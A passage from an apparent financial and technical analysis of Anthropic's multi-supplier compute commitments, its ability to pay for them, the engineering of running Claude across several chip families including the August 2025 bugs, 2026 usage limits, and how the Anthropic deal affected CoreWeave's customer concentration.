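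Anthropic raised the total to $900.9 billion on 10 November. About half of this, an estimated $451.2 billion, was for leases that had not begun by 30 September, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). Most of the rest is for purchases from cloud companies.

About $447.5 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments is due before the end of 2030, and almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Anthropic left out of this total another $150 billion to $175 billion for agreements without a fixed price. Most of the excluded amount is apparently for more TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, which Anthropic expected to cost $125 billion to $150 billion.

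Before these amendments, the press had reported several lower totals:

- **$517 billion** comes from The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, which counted deals with SpaceX, Google and other suppliers before the listing. It presumably added up their headline values, including maximums that Anthropic may never spend.
- **$567 billion** is the top of a range that Forlini took from the October prospectus. It combines $417 billion of contracts with the high estimate of $150 billion for the later TPUs, which Anthropic excludes from its own total. Forlini described the $417 billion as a deal signed on 31 December 2025, but Anthropic signed its large Google and Amazon contracts in March and April 2026. The date more likely marks the start of the period covered.
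- **$637 billion** is too much for the cloud contracts alone and too little for those contracts plus all the leases. It may include some of the leases or the later TPUs, but its make-up is unclear.
- **About $800 billion** is the estimate in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). It probably includes both cloud contracts and leases. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and Anthropic had $321.4 billion of leases at the end of June that had not begun. Those add up to about $796 billion.

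Kahn's own total, including chip leases, was up to $750 billion. The reports therefore differ mainly in whether they count leases and the later TPUs. Totals from the summer also soon went out of date, because Anthropic signed or amended $245 billion of commitments after June, according to AIStockWire.

### Which contracts Anthropic can leave

Anthropic can end its Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts early only after a serious breach that the supplier doesn't fix. It can also cancel undelivered blocks of Microsoft capacity, called tranches. That right could prove useful because Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was running late, Sean reported.

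The SpaceX agreements are much easier to leave. Anthropic can still end them with 90 days' notice, a term first disclosed in May, but only once their initial periods end in January and March 2027. It could give up the capacity by about mid-2027, after spending only a fraction of the $120.5 billion.

SpaceX has the same right and might want the machines back for its own models. Anthropic would then have three months to replace capacity that costs $3.1 billion a month. CoreWeave or another neocloud would struggle to supply that much that quickly.

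Anthropic has the right to cancel its $34.9 billion contract with Lambda because Lambda missed a deadline. It had "no current intention" of doing so, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *Anthropic新增约100亿美元算力采购承诺 Lambda协议存取消风险* (2026). Keeping the contract makes sense if replacement capacity would cost more. At the low end of CoreWeave's November prices, $20 million per megawatt a year, 350 megawatts would cost $42 billion over six years, about $7 billion more than Lambda's contract. Anthropic can also threaten to cancel when it asks Lambda for better terms.

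Nscale's contract depends on the company raising money to build. At the end of October, Dina reported in *Huang told Nscale to 'try less sleep'* (2026) that Nvidia was in talks to guarantee billions of dollars of debt for the project, and that Anthropic could withdraw if Nscale missed a funding deadline. A guarantee would let lenders rely on Nvidia's credit instead of Nscale's.

It was unclear in November whether Nvidia would go that far. Patience reported that Nvidia had promised "disciplined and selective" support for neoclouds, with commitments that apply only once a company has its own financing and capacity in operation. Nscale does not yet have either for this project. *Nscale eyes second $45bn deal with Anthropic after Microsoft setback* (Koopman, 2026) reported that the company was nonetheless discussing a second $45 billion contract with Anthropic in October.

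Across all suppliers, $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total belongs to agreements that a party can already terminate or that still depend on conditions such as financing, sites and permits. Only $4.3 billion of that $213.8 billion is due in the 12 months from September 2026. The SpaceX agreements alone would cost more than $4.3 billion in two months, so the $213.8 billion apparently excludes them. If the full total counts the SpaceX agreements at their maximum value, Anthropic may be able to exit around a third of its commitments.

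These exits let Anthropic refuse to pay Lambda or Nscale for a data center that hasn't been built, but Anthropic would then have less compute than it planned for.

### Could Anthropic pay?

Some critics said in April that Anthropic could not pay for all the computing it was ordering, a reasonable objection given the figures available then. Anthropic's first-quarter revenue of about $4.7 billion comes to about $19 billion a year, while the Google and Amazon minimums now average $27.5 billion a year combined.

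Revenue then grew much faster than the objection allowed for, reaching $17.0 billion in the third quarter, more than three times the first-quarter figure. Compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion that quarter, or 58 cents per dollar of revenue.

At the end of September, Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, almost twice the $69.8 billion of commitments due over the next 12 months. Mowshowitz calculated from the October prospectus that it had raised $141 billion in total and still had about $131 billion. Patience reported that the stock market listing in November raised a further $81.3 billion. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company was selling about 97 per cent of the shares itself, so it would receive nearly all the proceeds.

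In the third quarter, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because it spent $5.0 billion on expensive short-term compute and took a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations. The donation charge used no cash, and without it Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. But compute costs rose by 77 per cent in the quarter while revenue rose by 47 per cent, and if that continued for long, compute costs would equal all of Anthropic's revenue.

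The $69.8 billion due within a year is slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. To keep compute at 58 cents per dollar of revenue, Anthropic would need about $120 billion of revenue in those 12 months. Revenue would reach that level if it grew by about 24 per cent each quarter, roughly half the growth rate in the third quarter. Buying more compute would raise the revenue Anthropic needs.

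The years after that are harder to judge. This rough calculation covers October 2026 to the end of 2030. It includes the $447.5 billion of commitments due by then and assumes that all other cash operating costs stay at their third-quarter level of about $5.7 billion. Anthropic starts with its September cash and investments plus the full $81.3 billion from the listing.

| Average revenue per quarter | Total revenue to end of 2030 | Money at end of 2030 |
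|---|---|---|
| Half the third-quarter level, $8.5 billion | $144 billion | $186 billion short |
| Third-quarter level, $17.0 billion | $288 billion | $42 billion short |
| 15 per cent higher, $19.5 billion | $331 billion | about zero |
| Twice as high, $33.9 billion | $577 billion | $246 billion left |

Anthropic could thus meet its existing commitments through 2030 with only modest growth, though it would use up its savings. The calculation leaves out taxes, new contracts and the later TPUs, which would worsen its position. It also leaves out new financing and the option to cancel some contracts, which would help. The SpaceX agreements could be especially important in a downturn because they may account for around half of the $69.8 billion due in the first year, and Anthropic can leave them in 2027.

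So the objection was wrong for 2026 and probably for 2027. Even if CoreWeave's contract were worth $13 billion over five years, it would cost Anthropic only $2.6 billion a year, less than 4 per cent of its revenue at the third-quarter rate.

### Customers can leave sooner

The main danger is a fall in revenue. Kahn reported that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage. Many of them can reduce their use or end their contracts with little or no notice, but Anthropic must still pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

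At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in remaining performance obligations (contracted sales it had yet to deliver), a little over 2% of the $475 billion it had promised to cloud companies. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimums. These contracts pass some of its own obligations on to customers.

Existing customers have so far mostly bought more. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 per cent in September, so customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much in total, even after accounting for those who left. But a customer that increased its spending ninefold in a year can also cut it quickly, for example if a rival releases a better or cheaper model. Anthropic could respond by lowering its prices, but it would then earn less from the same machines.

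Chief executive Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic had to order capacity years before it knew how much revenue it would bring in, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). If the company ordered too little, customers would go to competitors, and if it ordered too much, it might be unable to pay. He said it planned around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expected to exceed about nine times out of ten.

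Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic still plans so cautiously, because it has not published the forecast. Its commitments and revenue have both grown greatly since he spoke, and the shortages of 2026 suggest that it ordered too little for that year.

Some suppliers have also agreed to lend or invest money, but Anthropic may have trouble getting it in a downturn. Google has promised up to $20 billion through 2030, subject to conditions that include revenue targets, and it can delay that funding if Anthropic misses those targets. Google's share purchases alongside the listing could also reduce the amount by up to $10 billion. Amazon's remaining $15 billion becomes available as Anthropic reaches computing capacity milestones. If sales fell and Anthropic slowed its expansion, it could lose access to money from both companies.

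### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic Direct is Anthropic's program of leasing dedicated data centers and chips, through which it has begun to take on more of the work that cloud companies do for it. The company began signing commitments for the program around the end of September 2026 and expects the program's share of its compute spending to grow.

Octagon AI listed Anthropic's earlier $50 billion agreement with Fluidstack as a commitment to that company, but Anthropic had announced it as an investment in data centers that Fluidstack would build specifically for Anthropic's needs.

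Direct could save Anthropic money because it would pay fewer intermediaries. CoreWeave's fees have to cover the interest it pays on its chips and the profit it aims to earn. If Anthropic leases the chips itself, it can avoid paying for the cloud company's profit and may get cheaper financing.

Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a plan, reported before the listing, in which a separate company would buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic, using about $36 billion of debt arranged by Apollo and Blackstone. The company would pay its lenders from Anthropic's rent, and Broadcom would cover part of the loss on the safer debt if the chips lost too much value. The reported sites were in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. The structure resembles CoreWeave's loans against customer contracts, but without a cloud company between Anthropic and the lenders.

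Broadcom has also agreed to let Anthropic postpone some of its chip rent by having a subsidiary pay with up to $42 billion of notes. Rijo reported that the notes carry 9 per cent interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter instead of collecting in cash. If Anthropic postponed $1 billion of rent for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion. The interest rate is higher than CoreWeave's average borrowing cost of 7.9 per cent, so Direct doesn't necessarily give Anthropic cheaper financing. Its advantage is that Anthropic can use the chips before earning the money to pay for them.

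Anthropic takes on more risk in return. Forlini put its rent under a five-year lease for the program at $125.2 billion, excluding interest. That averages $25 billion a year, nearly as much as the Google and Amazon minimums together. If a building is late, Anthropic may have leased chips with nowhere to install them, the problem CoreWeave had in 2025. Anthropic also owes the rent even if newer chips make the leased ones uneconomic.

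Securing data centers directly could eventually reduce Anthropic's need for CoreWeave, and the two companies may already be looking for the same buildings and power. But data centers take years to plan and build, and Anthropic needs more machines now. It will probably keep renting from neoclouds for several years, especially where they have Nvidia chips ready to use.

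## How Anthropic runs Claude across several suppliers and chips

Buying from ten suppliers helps Anthropic only if Claude runs well on all their machines. In a video for investors in November 2026, co-founder Tom Brown said that Anthropic trains and serves Claude on four families of chips: Nvidia GPUs, AMD GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium. He recalled that many people had once thought using different chips wasn't worth the effort. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, published extracts from a transcript of the video.

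### One model on different chips

Running a model means doing a long series of calculations. Any of these chips can do them, but doing them fast requires software written for the specific chip. Engineers divide the work among kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. A kernel written for a TPU won't run on an Nvidia GPU.

Programmers usually write kernels for Nvidia GPUs with CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for its own chips. For TPUs, they more often describe the whole calculation in Python, and a compiler called XLA turns it into instructions for the chip. Amazon's compiler for Trainium is called Neuron. A compiler determines the order of the steps and where each number is stored, so a bug in it can change Claude's answers even if Anthropic's own code is correct.

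The chips also have different amounts of memory. A one-terabyte model would need at least 13 Nvidia H100 GPUs (80 gigabytes each), 11 Trainium2 chips (96 gigabytes each), or four AMD MI355X GPUs (288 gigabytes each). Engineers have to split the model differently for each type of chip.

The parts of a split model constantly exchange results, so the best split also depends on the network. In an Nvidia NVL72 rack, switches let any of the 72 GPUs reach any other directly. Google links each TPU to its neighbors in a grid, so data for a distant chip passes through other chips on the way. A split that suits the Nvidia rack may leave TPUs waiting for data.

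Some of this work has to be repeated for each new chip generation, because kernels tuned for the old chip may use the new one poorly. When Amazon introduced its Trainium3 servers in December 2025, it promised more than four times the computing power and nearly four times the memory bandwidth of the previous generation (Fortune, 2025).

Engineers then have to check that Claude gives equally good answers everywhere. They check that the model's probabilities stay within a small tolerance and that its scores on test questions match. They can't require identical answers, because chips round numbers and add them in different orders. For example, if a chip keeps four digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 1,001. Billions of such differences can occasionally change a word in an answer.

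Finally, software has to send each request to a group of machines with the right version of Claude in memory and enough room for the user's text. Customers can send these requests directly to Anthropic or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud.

### The orchestration layer

Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it had built a "proprietary orchestration layer", software that chooses which jobs run on which chips across its cloud providers. Forlini reported that the software took years of investment, and that Anthropic credits it with lowering costs and reducing its dependence on any one supplier.

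Matching jobs to chips can save a lot of money. Suppose a batch of long documents costs $1 to run on GPUs and $2 on TPUs, while a batch of short questions costs $2 on GPUs and $1 on TPUs. A company that assigned batches at random would pay an average of $1.50 per batch. If it had enough of both chips to run every batch on the cheaper one, it would pay $1 per batch. These prices are invented, and real differences may be smaller.

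Anthropic hasn't published enough to show how much the software saves. Its compute costs fell sharply relative to revenue in the first half of 2026, but fast-growing sales and better algorithms could explain much of that. Brown called such efficiency gains "compute multipliers". A fourfold multiplier means 25 units of compute can train a model that used to need 100. A better model design can help on every chip, while a faster kernel helps on only one type.

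### Adding a supplier or adding a chip

CoreWeave rents out Nvidia GPUs, so Anthropic could reuse most of the kernels and tests it already had for Nvidia. Its engineers would still have to copy the model to CoreWeave securely, connect storage, and check the network and machines. They might also have to retune some kernels, since CoreWeave's chief executive said the order would cover several Nvidia architectures.

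Anthropic's deal with SpaceX shows how quickly it can put more Nvidia GPUs to use. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic said it would use all of the Colossus 1 data center, adding more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs within the month, according to a summary by aequai (2026). In the same announcement, it doubled subscribers' five-hour usage limits for Claude Code, its programming tool.

Colossus 1 has about 1.4 kilowatts of power capacity per GPU. At that rate, the 40 to 260 megawatts that Anthropic's CoreWeave contract might cover would run roughly 29,000 to 190,000 GPUs, or fewer if the chips are newer and draw more power.

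Brown said that getting Claude to run on a new type of chip used to take dozens of engineers months. But he said that Mythos, an Anthropic model, got Claude running on AMD GPUs in three days with almost no human help, writing or adapting nearly all the kernels.

The AMD result was narrower than Brown's description suggests. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*, reported that the three days covered prompt processing for one model, work that had previously taken up to 12 months. In prompt processing, the chips process a user's whole text at once, which keeps their arithmetic units busy. Generating the answer one piece at a time depends more on memory speed and needs different tuning. Engineers also have to make a new system reliable before customers use it. The three-day and 12-month figures may therefore cover different amounts of work, though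 even a partial port in three days is remarkable.

Anthropic hasn't said what it will run on CoreWeave's machines. Inference is an obvious use. Research experiments also suit rented GPUs, because researchers try many ideas on modest numbers of chips and much of the outside software they use is written for Nvidia first.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, could also use rented GPUs. The attempts can run on many clusters while a central one updates the model. Rounding differences matter more here because the training method depends on the probability the model gave each word it wrote, and a different chip may compute a slightly different probability.

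Anthropic is less likely to use CoreWeave for its largest training runs. In April 2026 Anthropic called Amazon its primary training provider and said it was using over one million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude. CoreWeave could still host a large run if Anthropic's order is near the top of the likely range and most of the machines are at one site.

### The bugs of August 2025

In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude's answers had gotten worse. Anthropic traced the problem to three separate bugs, which it explained on 17 September in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025).

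| Bug | Where it occurred | Models affected | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | mainly Anthropic's own service | Sonnet 4 | from 5 August, with a fix on 4 September |
| Corrupted text | TPU servers for Anthropic's own service | Opus 4 and 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| Wrong choice of next word | TPU servers for Anthropic's own service | Haiku 3.5, possibly some Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | almost two weeks from late August for Haiku 3.5 |

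The routing bug sent ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for very long texts. At first it affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to how requests were spread over servers made the problem worse, and in the worst hour on 31 August it affected 16 per cent. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as earlier ones, so some users got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message misrouted.

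This bug affected few requests made through other clouds, at most 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and less than 0.0004 per cent of requests on Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic gave no similar percentages for the other two bugs.

The corrupted text came from a faulty setting on TPU servers. Claude writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the setting sometimes gave a high probability to a token that made no sense. An English answer could contain Thai or Chinese characters, or a program an obvious error.

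The third bug was in the XLA compiler. Claude calculates a probability for every possible next token and then chooses among the most likely ones. Finding these exactly used to be slow on TPUs, so Anthropic used a faster, approximate method. The compiler sometimes translated this method incorrectly, which could exclude the most likely token. If that token had a probability of 90 per cent, Claude would have to choose among tokens that shared the remaining 10 per cent.

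An earlier workaround had hidden the compiler bug. Anthropic's engineers added it in December 2024, after finding that TPUs sometimes dropped the most likely token. One cause was that different parts of the program rounded probabilities with different precision, so they could rank different tokens first. In August 2025 the engineers corrected the rounding and removed the workaround, which exposed the compiler bug, a separate fault in the approximate method. The bug was hard to reproduce because the result could depend on which operations ran before or after it, or on whether debugging tools were on.

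Anthropic was slow to find the bugs partly because it relied on tests that didn't detect them. Before a full release, it ran standard test questions and safety tests, and tried changes on a small group of servers. Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so its test scores could stay high. Rare errors were also easy to miss because, at a rate of 0.8 per cent, only about eight in a thousand test requests would be misrouted, even if the test servers had the same fault.

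Privacy rules also slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback, which were often the ones they needed to see. The three bugs overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

Anthropic switched to the exact method for finding the most likely tokens, which had become fast enough, and used higher precision for some related calculations, accepting a small loss of speed. It also promised more sensitive tests, quality checks on its live service, and better tools for investigating complaints while preserving privacy. Since then it has added a fourth family of chips. It hasn't published error rates for each type of chip, so outsiders can't tell whether Claude is now more consistent across them.

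Critics saw the episode as a drawback of using so many types of chips. Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, asked whether the flexibility was worth the harm to development speed and customers' experience, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The evidence is mixed. The routing bug could have happened to a company with only one type of chip. The other two bugs occurred only on TPUs, so they didn't affect requests on Nvidia and Trainium machines. Using several types of chips created more places for bugs to appear, but it also limited how many users each bug could reach.

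### Is it worth using several chips?

The best reason for using several types of chip is that Anthropic can buy more chips in total. A developer tied to Nvidia has to compete with most of the industry for the same GPUs. Anthropic can also order TPUs and Trainium, and it was short of capacity even with all three.

Using several kinds of chips protects Anthropic less well against a shortage further up the supply chain. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all rely heavily on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and on a few makers of memory chips. A shortage of TSMC's manufacturing capacity or of memory chips could slow deliveries of all four companies' chips at once.

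Having alternatives also strengthens Anthropic in negotiations. If Nvidia-based clouds raise their prices, Anthropic can plan to put more of its next order on TPUs. But this mainly helps with new contracts. Anthropic can't credibly threaten to stop buying from Google or Amazon soon, because it has long minimum commitments to both.

The engineers are a small expense. Even 200 of them at $1 million a year each would add $200 million, about half a per cent of Anthropic's compute costs at the third-quarter rate. Using its chips 1 per cent more efficiently would save about twice that. The bigger drawbacks are delays to new features while engineers adapt and test them on each chip, and failures like those of 2025.

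Capacity can also sit idle because it's the wrong kind of chip. Suppose Anthropic has 100 units of GPUs and 100 of TPUs, and a new model needs 130 units but so far runs only on GPUs. Anthropic is 30 units short, although it has 200 in total. It could move older models to the TPUs, but if those models and its research need only 60 units, it pays for 40 idle units.

These costs should fall if AI models can write most of the software for a new chip. Anthropic could then switch suppliers more easily, and Nvidia would lose some of the protection that CUDA gives it. But other developers could use AI in the same way, so Anthropic's years of experience with different chips would be less of an advantage. Anthropic may eventually add chips of its own. The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude’s Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors* reported that the company was testing how much its models could help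 design them.

### Suppliers that are also competitors

Anthropic can switch between chips more easily than it can avoid the companies that provide them. In its prospectus, Anthropic called its relationships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft "multifaceted and complex". All three supply it with compute, have invested in it and use its models, but they also develop AI products that compete with Claude.

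| Company | Main chips for Anthropic | Cloud service selling Claude | Its own AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Trainium | Bedrock | Nova |
| Google | TPU | Vertex AI | Gemini |
| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | Foundry | MAI |

Anthropic also relies on these companies to sell Claude. In April, Anthropic said that more than 100,000 customers were running Claude on Amazon Bedrock. A dispute with Amazon could therefore cause Anthropic to lose customers as well as chips.

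The main danger is that a supplier will keep scarce machines for its own products. A supplier's investment in Anthropic gives some protection, because the supplier loses money if Anthropic does badly, but that protection is limited. Rijo reported that Amazon's stake in Anthropic is capped at 12 per cent, so Amazon would bear at most about 12 cents of every dollar Anthropic lost in value, while it keeps all the profit from its own AI products. Amazon's income from renting machines to Anthropic is probably a stronger reason to treat it well. If Amazon refused to deliver, it could lose that income, because Anthropic might use its right to end the contract.

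Anthropic also warned investors that suppliers could learn about its business from its orders. A large request for chips in one place might suggest that Anthropic is about to train a new model, and a rise in inference might show which products are selling.

CoreWeave has no rival to Claude, but its contract is so small that it eases this conflict only slightly. Even if that contract is worth $13 billion, Lambda and Nscale, which don't sell competing models either, could together provide about six times as much if they deliver. SpaceX provides a lot of capacity quickly, but it develops competing models too.

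CoreWeave also serves several of Anthropic's rivals, and if machines were scarce, it would have good reason to favor the largest of those rivals. CoreWeave's Nvidia chips also leave Anthropic dependent on Nvidia, which invested in both companies.

### Limits on Claude users in 2026

Anthropic said in its 2025 postmortem that it never lowers model quality because of demand. When it is short of machines, it can instead limit usage, slow requests or raise prices.

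In May, the SpaceX capacity partly eased the spring shortage. Besides doubling the five-hour limits, Anthropic stopped lowering Claude Code limits at peak times for Pro and Max subscribers. A week later it put outside agent tools on a separate monthly credit, as Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported. Agents can work for hours without a person typing, so one subscriber can use far more computing than the monthly fee covers.

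Anthropic tightened limits again by September, cutting Claude Code's weekly allowance by 17 per cent, according to Verdantix's *Enterprise Software Vendors Should Heed Warning From Anthropic’s Usage Limit Reduction* (2026). Because the five-hour limit controls how fast someone can work and the weekly limit controls the total, a heavy user could work faster than before May and still run out earlier in the week.

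Users had complained loudly in August. The AI Downside's *'The Claude Pro Is Consumed Within an Hour'* (2026) collected posts on the forum Hacker News by people who said they had used up their paid allowance within an hour. The posts show that some heavy users were frustrated, but not how many, because satisfied customers have little reason to post.

Futurum's November survey is better evidence because it covered both Claude and its rivals. It found that limits were a much more common problem with Claude. But a company that hit a limit once could count the same as one that hit it every day. Companies that use Claude for long programming tasks would also hit limits more often than companies that mostly ask short questions, even if every AI developer had the same spare capacity.

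Anthropic made some of its terms more generous that autumn. In October it began giving subscribers on its $100, $200 and $500 monthly plans credits of the same value for its API, the service through which programmers connect their own software to Claude. In November it priced its new Fable 5.2 model 20 per cent below Fable 5.1, Willison reported. These changes are some evidence that Anthropic was not desperately short of machines, because they encouraged more use. But it may have made them to keep customers, as OpenAI soon matched the credits and was also competing on price, or because the new model cost less to run.

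## How far the deal diversified CoreWeave's customers

Microsoft provided 62 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, and one other company provided 15 per cent, Fortune reported. In 2025, Microsoft's share rose to about 67 per cent and no other customer reached 10 per cent, according to CoreWeave's *Form 10-K* (2026). CoreWeave's latest annual figures at the time of the Anthropic deal therefore showed it becoming more dependent on Microsoft.

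Microsoft's 67 per cent came to about $3.4 billion. Take-or-pay terms protect CoreWeave while a contract lasts, so the main danger comes when it ends. If a customer that large left, CoreWeave would still owe rent on the buildings and interest on its debt, so the customer can use the threat of leaving to bargain for a lower price.

At the end of 2025, a single customer, presumably Microsoft, accounted for 68 per cent of what customers owed CoreWeave, so one late payment could have left the company short of cash. CoreWeave also warned investors that work for its biggest customers could delay its other projects.

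### The contracts with OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic

CoreWeave began to reduce its dependence on Microsoft a year before it signed its deal with Anthropic. The financial newsletter longyield put OpenAI's total commitments to CoreWeave at roughly $22.4 billion. The two orders with known values account for all but about $4 billion of that.

| Date | Customer | Value | Runs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | OpenAI | up to $11.9 billion | October 2030 |
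| 2025 | OpenAI | about $4 billion | |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | up to $6.5 billion | May 2031 |
| September 2025 | Meta | up to $14.2 billion | December 2031 |
| Early 2026 | Jane Street | $6 billion | |
| 9 April 2026 | Meta | $21 billion | |
| 10 April 2026 | Anthropic | probably $2–13 billion | |
| July–August 2026 | not named | over $25 billion | |

Anthropic was a new customer, but its contract was much smaller than Meta's second order, which CoreWeave had announced a day earlier. That order brought Meta's total orders to about $35 billion, well above OpenAI's.

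### Customers, revenue and backlog

Whether CoreWeave diversified in 2025 depends on what one counts.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | | up about 150% during 2025 |
| Microsoft's share of revenue | 62% in 2024 | 67% in 2025 |
| Largest customer's share of backlog | about 85% at the start of 2025 | no more than 35% at the end |

The customer count and backlog figures come from *CEO Michael Intrator's 2025 Letter to Shareholders*. Quartr's *CoreWeave (CRWV) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026) gives nearly the same growth rate for customers spending over $1 million a year, so the letter probably counted only those customers.

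A customer count is the weakest of these measures because a company that spends $1 million counts as much as one that spends $1 billion. CoreWeave's claim to serve nine of the ten leading AI developers has the same weakness.

Backlog is the money customers have promised to pay CoreWeave later. Shares of backlog and shares of current revenue moved in opposite directions in 2025 because a contract adds to backlog when it is signed but to revenue only after CoreWeave delivers. BitcoinMiningStock's *CoreWeave, Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call* reports that the largest customer's share of backlog had fallen to about 50 per cent by the middle of the year. OpenAI and Meta had promised billions of dollars by then or would soon do so, but each still provided less than a tenth of the year's revenue.

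In its first-quarter 2026 report, CoreWeave (2026) expected to earn only 36 per cent of its contracted revenue within two years.

### Revenue shares in 2026

CoreWeave's revenue became much less concentrated during 2026. Its quarterly reports give the share of every customer that provides at least 10 per cent of revenue, but use letters instead of names. The first-quarter figures below come from CoreWeave, and the second- and third-quarter figures come from *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026).

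A common way to measure concentration is to square each customer's share and add up the results. A company with one customer scores 1, and a company with four equal customers scores 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. Dividing 1 by the score gives the number of equal customers that would produce the same score. CoreWeave doesn't publish shares below 10 per cent, so the table gives a range. The low end is the score if all the other customers are tiny, and the high end is the score if as many as possible are just under 10 per cent.

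| Period | Customers with 10% or more | Sum of squared shares | Equal customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 62%, 15% | 0.41–0.43 | 2.3–2.5 |
| 2025 | 67% | 0.45–0.48 | 2.1–2.2 |
| First quarter 2026 | A 45%, B 20% | 0.24–0.28 | 3.6–4.1 |
| Second quarter 2026 | A 36%, B 26%, C 10% | 0.21–0.23 | 4.3–4.8 |
| Third quarter 2026 | B 30%, A 24% | 0.15–0.19 | 5.2–6.8 |

Customer A is probably Microsoft. CoreWeave reported that A accounted for 70 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025, and only Microsoft was that large a customer. The same table puts A at 33 per cent for the first nine months of 2026. The letters seem to have stayed the same during 2026, because A's shares of revenue in the first three quarters add up to about $2.74 billion, which matches that 33 per cent. Sean still cautions against assuming that A is always the same company, because CoreWeave warns that its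 letters may stand for different customers than in earlier reports.

If A is Microsoft, it paid CoreWeave about $915 million in the third quarter of 2025 and $879 million a year later. Its share of CoreWeave's revenue fell from 67 to 24 per cent almost entirely because revenue from other customers grew, so CoreWeave diversified without losing Microsoft's business.

Customer B paid about $1.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI is the best guess, since its $22.4 billion of commitments would average about $1.1 billion a quarter if they ran for about five years. Customer B provided at least two fifths of CoreWeave's revenue growth over the year. Revenue from customers other than A and B also rose, from at most $450 million to about $1.7 billion, so the improvement didn't come only from one large customer replacing another.

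Anthropic can't have contributed much to the fall in customer concentration in 2026. Sean reported that about 90 per cent of the growth came from existing customers, which leaves around $230 million for all new customers. If CoreWeave counts Anthropic as new, Anthropic provided at most about 6 per cent of revenue that quarter. Most of the fall must have come from contracts CoreWeave signed earlier.

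### What Anthropic added to the backlog

The Anthropic contract affected the backlog sooner, but Meta's expansion had a larger effect in the opposite direction. A rough model of the backlog at the end of 2025 shows this. In the model, OpenAI accounts for $22 billion and Meta for $14 billion, close to the maximum values of their contracts. Microsoft accounts for $9 billion, assuming that it held 85 per cent of the roughly $15 billion CoreWeave had under contract a year earlier, paid $3.4 billion during 2025, and ordered nothing new. The remaining $22 billion is split equally among 22 hypothetical customers.

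| | Backlog | Largest customer | Sum of squared shares | Equal customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $67 billion | OpenAI, 33% | 0.17 | 5.7 |
| After Meta adds $21 billion | $88 billion | Meta, 40% | 0.23 | 4.3 |
| Then Anthropic adds $2 billion | $90 billion | Meta, 39% | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| Or Anthropic adds $7 billion | $95 billion | Meta, 37% | 0.21 | 4.8 |
| Or Anthropic adds $13 billion | $101 billion | Meta, 35% | 0.19 | 5.1 |

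In this model, the Anthropic contract reversed between a sixth and two thirds of the increase in concentration caused by Meta's order, so the two deals together left the backlog more concentrated than before. Adding a customer reduces the existing customers' shares, but a contract worth a few billion dollars was too small to offset a $21 billion order from Meta, which was already among the largest customers. The exact numbers depend on the guesses about Microsoft and the smaller customers, and the model leaves out other contracts from early 2026, such as Jane Street's.

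The effect on revenue will also be modest. A $7 billion contract over five years would bring in $350 million a quarter once CoreWeave had delivered everything. If that were added to revenue for the third quarter of 2026, it would make up just under 9 per cent of the total, too little for CoreWeave to have to report it separately. The threshold for separate reporting would rise to nearly $500 million in the fourth quarter, because CoreWeave's forecast for the year, as Dina reported it, implies revenue of $4.7 billion to $5.0 billion for that quarter.

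### Customers that could get into trouble together

Squared shares measure only the size of customers, not how likely each one is to pay or whether several might stop buying at once.

CoreWeave now depends less on Microsoft, but Microsoft is one of the most creditworthy companies in the world. Meta is a strong replacement because it can pay from its advertising profits, and lenders have charged CoreWeave less on loans backed by Meta's contracts. OpenAI has relied much more on money from investors. Anthropic has plenty of cash for a contract of this size, but its revenue could fall quickly.

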